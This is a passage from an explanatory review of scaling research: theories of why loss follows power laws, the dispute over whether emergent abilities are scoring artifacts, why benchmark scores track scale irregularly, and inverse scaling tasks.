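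Learning the next skill removes a share of the remaining reducible loss equal to that skill's frequency divided by the total frequency of all skills not yet learned, which is about α/n. With α = 0.5 and 100 skills learned, the share is 0.5%. The first 100 skills have removed about 92% of the original reducible loss, and a 0.5% drop in the remainder would be hard to notice on a graph. But for the roughly 1 in 2,650 predictions that need skill 101, the loss falls from b to a all at once, so a test made up entirely of such predictions would go from failure to success.

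The steps get smaller as the model grows. After 10,000 skills, the next one removes only 0.005% of the remaining reducible loss, although the task that needs it improves just as abruptly. With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times as many skills. Going from 100 skills to 400 therefore looks like a smooth halving of the reducible loss, but it consists of 300 separate jumps.

The curve also does not show which skills these are. The derivation uses only the number of skills and how often each is needed, so a developer could forecast the loss at 400 skills exactly without knowing whether long division was among them. Capabilities would still be predictable in principle. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but nobody has such a ranked list of skills for a real corpus.

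To show that the mechanism can work, they built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask required a small network to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, while individual subtasks went abruptly from unlearned to learned, roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the network's size than when they varied the amount of data. They suspected that a network's random starting weights somewhat influenced which subtasks it learned. Even on this data, which was designed to satisfy the theory, the measured exponent for training steps was about 0.45, while the theory implied about 0.29.

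### Tests on real language models

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes trained on the same text. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory suggests. More often it fell at several sizes.

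Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual loss curves by supposing that most tokens depend on many skills, as height depends on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because a gradual curve could consist of many small steps or of no steps at all. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because they trained only one model at each size.

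In their other test, they tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same internal machinery for them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the text continued a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, a graph of their sizes on log-log axes should have a slope of −(α+1). They had estimated α = 0.083 from the loss of the Pythia models, so the expected slope was about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

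Michaud and colleagues fairly call this roughly compatible with the theory, but the measurement is so imprecise that the theory was unlikely to fail the test. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 puts α between 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and the 0.348 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. On the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The expected slope is uncertain too. Barkeshli and colleagues found that Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, and that including one changes the exponent by a factor of nearly two.

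The theory also predicts how loss falls with the amount of data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the last skill it learns from D examples is the one for which D × p_n equals that number. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D to the power −α/(α+1). The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the size exponent. Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents were slightly closer to this relation than to equality. The corrected exponents are closer to equality. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, while the theory gives a data exponent of 0.26 for that size exponent.

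*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model gives accurate exponents for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps, so the two exponents are equal. Neither model works if the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true of words, because the exponent for model size would then be zero.

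### Power laws without power laws in the data

The quantization model derives a power law in the loss by assuming a power law in the skills. Other theories do the same with other properties of the data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) exactly solves a mathematical model in which power laws in the statistics of a dataset become power laws in the loss, and performance levels off where the power law in the data ends.

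Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They made a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by wandering from point to point. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. When they trained small transformers to predict the next point, the loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with an average squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

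The exponents were about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data, far higher than for language, so this simple task may not involve the same mechanism. Even a program that only counted how often each point followed another would reduce its excess loss as 1/D. But the experiment shows that a power law in the loss is not, by itself, evidence of a power law in the frequencies of skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law differently, from an exponential distribution of the heights of barriers that training has to overcome.

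### Deriving exponents in advance

A theory that calculated the exponent from the data, before anyone fitted a curve to losses, would be much more convincing than one that explained it afterwards. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) state that no earlier theory could do this for any modern language model trained on natural text. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in general, but classify scaling laws as empirical and list predicting them among the open problems.

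Cagnetta and colleagues offer a theory for the case where the amount of data limits performance. With more text, they argue, a model can make use of words further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal shows that the furthest distance the model can use grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token also falls as the context gets longer, approaching its floor as n^(−γ). Putting these together,

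L − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They measured both quantities in two text datasets. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Training on ten times as much text should therefore let a model use context 3.7 times as long and cut its reducible loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. They also trained small transformers from scratch, and the learning curves agreed with both predictions, though the margins of error for Wikipedia were fairly wide.

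This is progress because the formula has no adjustable constants, but it still depends on training runs. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained. They also assume that a model quickly learns to make good use of any text within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. Their experiments tested distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

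Liu and Gore, whose hypothesis is that current language models all share the same exponents, trace them to general features of the models instead of to the text. They write the loss as

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is a measure of training time that takes the learning rate into account, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's final scores into probabilities, when the probabilities it has to learn are concentrated on a few tokens. The 1/m term comes from superposition. The 1/ℓ term arises because many layers do similar work, so their errors average out. A model's parameter count is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, it grows as the cube of the width, and the two terms together fall as N^(−1/3).

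Fits to four Pythia models, with the time exponent free to vary, gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker because the models cover a narrow range of widths and depths. The corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are also close to one third.

These values are roughly twice Cagnetta and colleagues' data exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right, with the statistics of language setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later, once the model's predictions are sharper. Barkeshli and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. They trained two-layer transformers on progressively richer artificial text, and the size exponent fell from 0.98 for text generated from word-pair frequencies to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text generated by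 a two-layer one. Liu and Gore allow that other sets of exponents exist but don't establish what determines which set applies, which a forecaster would need to know beforehand.

If the exponents are fixed, the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ remain to be explained. They determine how wide a model should be for its depth and how much text it should train on, but there is no formula for them yet. Liu and Gore say, for instance, that it is still unclear exactly how c₁ depends on the distribution of the next token.

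### One curve, several mechanisms

All three main accounts can produce the same power law. The table shows what would have to be true under each account for reducible loss to fall as N^(−1/3), which is close to the trend in the Chinchilla data. The last column is inferred from each account.

| Account | What a larger model gains | What gives an exponent of 1/3 | How one ability would improve |
|---|---|---|---|
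| Data manifold | Finer distinctions between inputs | A manifold with 12 dimensions | Gradually |
| Superposition | Less interference between features | Width and depth that grow in proportion | Gradually |
| Quantization | More skills | Skill frequencies that fall as k^(−4/3) | Abruptly |

Nobody could tell from the loss curve alone which row is true. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly or that they improve in hidden jumps. More precise loss measurements would help only a little, because the numbers and mechanisms in the first two columns can each be adjusted to fit a slightly different exponent.

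The accounts may also be compatible. Liu and colleagues point out that their toy network gives the same result as the quantization model when features overlap little. They also suggest that superposition mainly affects the tables that represent tokens, while the layers in between learn skills or fit a manifold. If so, several mechanisms could contribute to a single model's loss curve.

To tell the theories apart, researchers have to test predictions about something other than the total loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter a model's width or the statistics of its features. Researchers could test the quantization model by making one skill more common in the training text, then checking whether models acquire it at a smaller size and whether they still acquire it all at once.

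## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the dispute over scoring

The loss curve alone can't show whether individual abilities improve gradually or abruptly, so researchers have looked at scores on particular tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the best-known examples of abrupt gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In few-shot prompting, this means that scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

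### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues plotted published results on eight few-shot tasks against training compute, using the five model families in the table. They trained no new models. The table's last column is calculated from their compute figures.

| Family | Developer | Models | Parameters | Compute of the largest model relative to the next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 14 times |
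| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5 times |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 66 times |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 9 times |

Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. One was a set of short arithmetic problems, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until 68 billion. The other three were transliterating phonetic script, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The remaining four tasks covered truthfulness, directions in a grid made of text, exam questions (MMLU), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context).

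Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a different design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

To find out how common such jumps were, two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. The emergent share, about a third, fits Ganguli and colleagues' impression that jumps are a minority but not especially rare. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks did, even though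 GPT-3's addition was one of the first examples.

As with GPT-3's addition scores, many of these curves have too few points to show how steep the rise was. On MMLU, the whole rise occurs between the two largest models in both the Gopher and Chinchilla families, a 43-fold difference in compute for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla.

The models date from 2020 to 2022, so the scales in these graphs, like GPT-3's addition figures, are now only of historical interest. Wei and colleagues already listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. They suggested better training data and architecture as possible reasons.

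### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly. But suppose the answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent,

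exact-match score = p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 nats | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 0.5 | 60% |

The first model already gets half the tokens right, but its exact-match score is almost zero. On a test with 100 questions, it has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would probably appear unable to do the task at all. The later rise to 60% would then seem sudden.

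The formula also implies that exact match rises later for longer answers. It reaches 37% when the loss per token is 1/L, which is 0.2 nats for a five-token answer and 0.1 nats for a ten-token one. The logarithm of the score is −Lℓ, which changes as smoothly as the loss. This may help explain why OpenAI could extrapolate the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong together, and it then gets whole answers right more often than the formula implies. They used the formula to show that a smooth improvement can produce a curve of roughly the right shape, and tested the idea on real models.

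### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped when answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement looked smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

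This is good evidence that the small models scored zero partly because they were tested on too few questions. It is weaker evidence that progress between the models was smooth, because there were only four, and the gap between the models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters makes it hard to tell smooth progress from a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other models, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. Using Wei's hand-made labels, they found jumps under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice grade, the second of which gives a model one point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since commonly used metrics will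 account for many jumps whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a formula that divides the total change in a family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. The formula works badly for a family of three models, such as PaLM, because a perfectly steady rise gets a value of 2, while a flat stretch followed by a jump gets only about 1.4. They treated the formula as only suggestive, so they also checked the hand-made labels.

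"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored LaMDA's outputs on tasks where its multiple choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made image models look emergent. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a particular size. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only for several correct classifications in a row. These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that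 it created any particular jump in a language model.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that exact match could hide gradual progress, but still saw jumps when they re-scored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably answer that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare stretches of words, and in their simulations a slight rise in the error rate per token made both fall sharply. But Wei and colleagues also measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six tasks. The loss fell even while the usual scores were at chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On the three tasks that required written answers, however, it began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores jumped.

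Sudden jumps on multiple-choice benchmarks are harder to attribute to scoring. The model only has to pick one option, so its score doesn't depend on getting every token of a long answer right. A tiny change in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. Its score will jump only if many answers become correct at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

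Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their experiments support this limited conclusion, but Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage existed only because of programmers' choice of metric.

### Comparing models at equal loss

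Schaeffer and colleagues had changed the metric on the vertical axis of the graphs. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the horizontal axis, plotting scores against pretraining loss because model size had become a poor guide to ability. For example, LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, had beaten GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

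Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also completed 28 smaller training runs of up to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. When plotted against training loss, the scores of different-sized models on each benchmark fell on nearly the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. The scores mostly did not line up when plotted against compute.

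On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on all four.

Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have. This also accounts for thresholds in model size. If all the models in a family train on the same amount of text, loss falls with size as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant. An ability that appears at a loss of η then appears at

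N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The required model size is sensitive to the loss floor. With α = 0.35, a 10% error in the gap between the threshold and the floor changes the required size by roughly 30%.

To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the models gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, but it still began to improve only at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without the answers getting better. Suppose a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second model scores better even though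 neither has learned anything about the questions.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved early but did not fall below 0.75, the score for guessing evenly among four options. The improvement could therefore come from models becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA test. They think the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown. The general objection is sound even if they are wrong about the calculation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is also about what a metric shows about mastery of the task.

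The loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness, because larger models may give more probability to the correct option and the wrong ones alike. Wei and colleagues had seen this in LaMDA, where average log-probabilities for correct and incorrect options rose together and separated only at larger scales. A smooth measure that ignores the wrong options can therefore improve well before the model can pick out the correct one.

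Du and colleagues' results have limits too. They re-scored only the two multiple-choice exams, so exact match could still obscure gradual progress on GSM8K. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer. On all four benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss passed the threshold, then climbed gradually. This fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which requires scores to leave chance at some point, better than Schaeffer and colleagues' description of it as sharp and unpredictable.

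Researchers have since found abrupt changes on other continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several properties of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, shift at the same time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters when their addition was scored with a continuous error measure.

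### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also come from two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in the results of 56 models on MMLU. They divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each group separately. To avoid the problem with the Brier score, they used a version that depends only on the correct option's share of the options' total probability.

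As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, in a U shape, while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. At lower compute, gains in one group roughly offset losses in the other, so the overall score barely moved. It began to climb steeply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started to improve again. Wu and Lo found the same opposing trends, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks.

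One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. On average, smaller models gave this answer a probability of 0.18, but they gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question without the negation, and so do worse for a while before improving. For the easy questions, they offer double descent as a possible explanation. This is a known pattern in which error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

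Some of the early divergence may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. A model that guesses evenly among four options gets the same score on every question. If somewhat larger models become more confident without becoming more accurate, they will do better on some questions and worse on others. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the average performance of the models below the jump, so sorting would put the lucky guesses in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group. The heat question suggests that some errors are systematic, but one example can't show how many.

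Their results partly support the scoring explanation. With the continuous score, the jump on the Persian questions became a smooth rise, but the jumps on MMLU and arithmetic remained. They also propose extrapolating the easy and hard groups separately, averaging the two curves and converting the average into accuracy. They report that this method captures the jump well on three datasets, using only models below the jump. But they already knew that these tasks jumped, and they chose each threshold by looking at the accuracy curve.

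### A smooth score and a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that exact match and small test sets can make steady progress look sudden, so a jump in such a score isn't enough to show that the model itself changed abruptly. Du and colleagues showed that this doesn't explain every case, because on at least two large exams the models' probabilities stayed no better than guessing until loss had fallen far enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The disagreement is partly about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the word should still apply to an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail score but improves continuously on a finer one.

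For forecasting, what someone could have known beforehand matters more than the choice of word. Schaeffer and colleagues found metrics that improved smoothly on tasks where others had already published jumps. With dozens of metrics available, a researcher can often find a smooth one afterwards, but a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the large model's results, extrapolate it correctly and convert it into the score that matters. Wei and colleagues made much the same point about their loss measurements, which improved steadily but did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. A loss threshold has the same problem, since Du and colleagues could locate theirs only because some of their models had crossed it.

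Users also often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs a correct ten-token answer, the rise from 0.1% to 60% is a real change in what the model can do, even if the probability of getting each token right rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

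The conversion is even harder for long answers, because small errors in the per-token probability compound. If a forecaster expects each token to be right with probability 0.99 and the true figure is 0.98, then under the independence formula the forecaster would predict a 37% success rate on a hundred-token answer, while the true rate would be 13%.

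## Why task scores follow scale less regularly than loss

Multiple-choice scores aren't affected by errors that compound over a long answer, but they still follow scale much less regularly than training loss does. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in how benchmarks turn a model's probabilities into a score.

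### From probabilities to accuracy

The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is minus the loss on that answer. It then has three steps:

1. Taking the exponential gives the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written.
2. Dividing this by the total probability of the options on offer gives the correct option's share.
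3. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

The wrong options come in at the second step. From there on, a model's score can get worse even though it predicts the correct answer better. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives most of its probability to text that is neither of them. In a larger model the correct option's probability doubles, but the wrong option's rises fivefold:

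| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 nats | 3.22 nats |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct option's share | 67% | 44% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score also gets worse, so using a continuous metric doesn't avoid the problem.

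To see how much this matters in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Two of the families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, contain models of many sizes. For the other three, they mostly used copies saved at intervals during training. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute within each family, where 1 means a perfect match.

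The main example is ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, its correlation with scale was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Taking the exponential didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. When the score was instead the correct option's share of the probability assigned to all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting this share into a Brier score changed little, but converting it into accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

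Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather, in which averages are predictable and individual cases are not, may understate how predictable individual cases can be. On most ARC Challenge questions, the log probability of the correct answer rose fairly steadily with compute. Much of the irregularity appeared only when the benchmark compared that answer with particular wrong ones.

Part of the further drop for accuracy occurs because the score on one question can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest of a family's eight models gets a question right, the improvement is perfectly orderly, but the rank correlation between score and compute is only 0.58. Binary scoring can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the correct option's share is continuous.

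Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4 on every question in a four-option test, and the three wrong options total 0.6. If each wrong option has 0.2, the model gets every question right. If one wrong option has the full 0.6, the model gets every question wrong. A forecaster who knew the average probability of the correct options and of the wrong ones therefore still couldn't tell whether accuracy would be 0% or 100%.

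Forecasting accuracy this way would require forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. However, among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately. They made no forecasts themselves, since they calculated the correlations from complete model families, including the largest models. They studied only multiple-choice tests, so their explanation may not apply to written answers.

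### How many tasks improve predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often task scores follow a simple curve. They used published results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, a task score y depends on the loss x on some validation text as

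y = a × e^(cx) + b

where a, b and c are constants. The score is then a straight-line function of e^(cx), which makes it easy to extrapolate.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved in this predictable way. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, improved very noisily, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a flat stretch. The tasks included well-known benchmarks such as HellaSwag, BoolQ and parts of BIG-Bench.

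Gadre and colleagues had been more optimistic about the same experiments, but the two conclusions are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the Gadre paper as finding that scores on individual tasks could be hard to predict, while combined results from dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends.

The 39% figure is not a general rate. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks into categories themselves, and the line between a noisy trend and no trend is partly a matter of judgment. A task's category can also change with the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both teams had used, and three showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The two teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer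 options.

Some tasks that look trendless may improve predictably over a wider range of models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' results, which covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend was easier to see across Gadre and colleagues' wider range. Software errors can also distort a trend. Lourie and colleagues left one task, SIQA, out of their analysis because the test software that Gadre and colleagues used had incorrect answers for it.

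They also acknowledge that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better methods could make task scores easier to predict. But their results show that a developer can't assume a task will follow a simple curve just because it did in someone else's experiment.

### The choice of validation text

To compare models that trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same validation text, because some text is easier to predict. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation text can change which training corpus looks better.

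They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They measured loss first on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. The task scores were the same in both cases, and only the losses changed:

| Task | At equal loss on C4 | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4-trained models score higher |
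| CoQA | RedPajama-trained models score higher | C4-trained models score higher |

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little. Models trained on C4 are therefore relatively bad at predicting code, which raises their loss but doesn't change their task scores. A C4-trained model then has the same loss as a weaker RedPajama-trained model and looks better by comparison.

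Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss score about equally on tasks, but all their models had trained on the same corpus. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability when models train on different corpora, and whether two models have equal loss depends on the validation text.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is the most direct exception to the idea that lower loss brings better scores. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced Hindsight Neglect. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the tasks on other models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that the decline wasn't limited to one series. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. People had little difficulty with the winning tasks, with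 crowd workers agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Asked for a quote ending in "heavy", the model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" |
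| The model imitates human errors | Modus Tollens | Told that John has a dog if he has a pet, and that he has no dog, the model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Asked to round 93786.33378597 to 2 significant digits, the model chooses 93786.33 over 94000 |
| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | After nine problems with the answer 39 and one with the answer 35, the model answers 35 when the answer is 39 |

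The first two causes follow naturally from next-token prediction. On the web, "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder", so giving that word a high probability lowers the loss. People also make logical mistakes, and a model that predicts their writing well will predict the mistakes too. On tasks that require a different ending or correct logic, the improvement in loss may itself cause the decline in scores.

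Some of the evidence for inverse scaling, in which larger models score worse, is weaker than it looks. On the Modus Tollens task, smaller models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but the correct answer to all 1,236 questions was "Yes". A small model that favoured "Yes" every time, for whatever reason, would get a perfect score without using logic. We also can't use the Inverse Scaling Prize to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because entrants searched for tasks that showed it. No entry won the larger prizes, partly because many did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in real use.

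Further training to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its errors, the decline was stronger in some models trained this way.

### Trends that changed direction

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, scores fell and then rose as the models grew, and on Repetitive Algebra they rose throughout.

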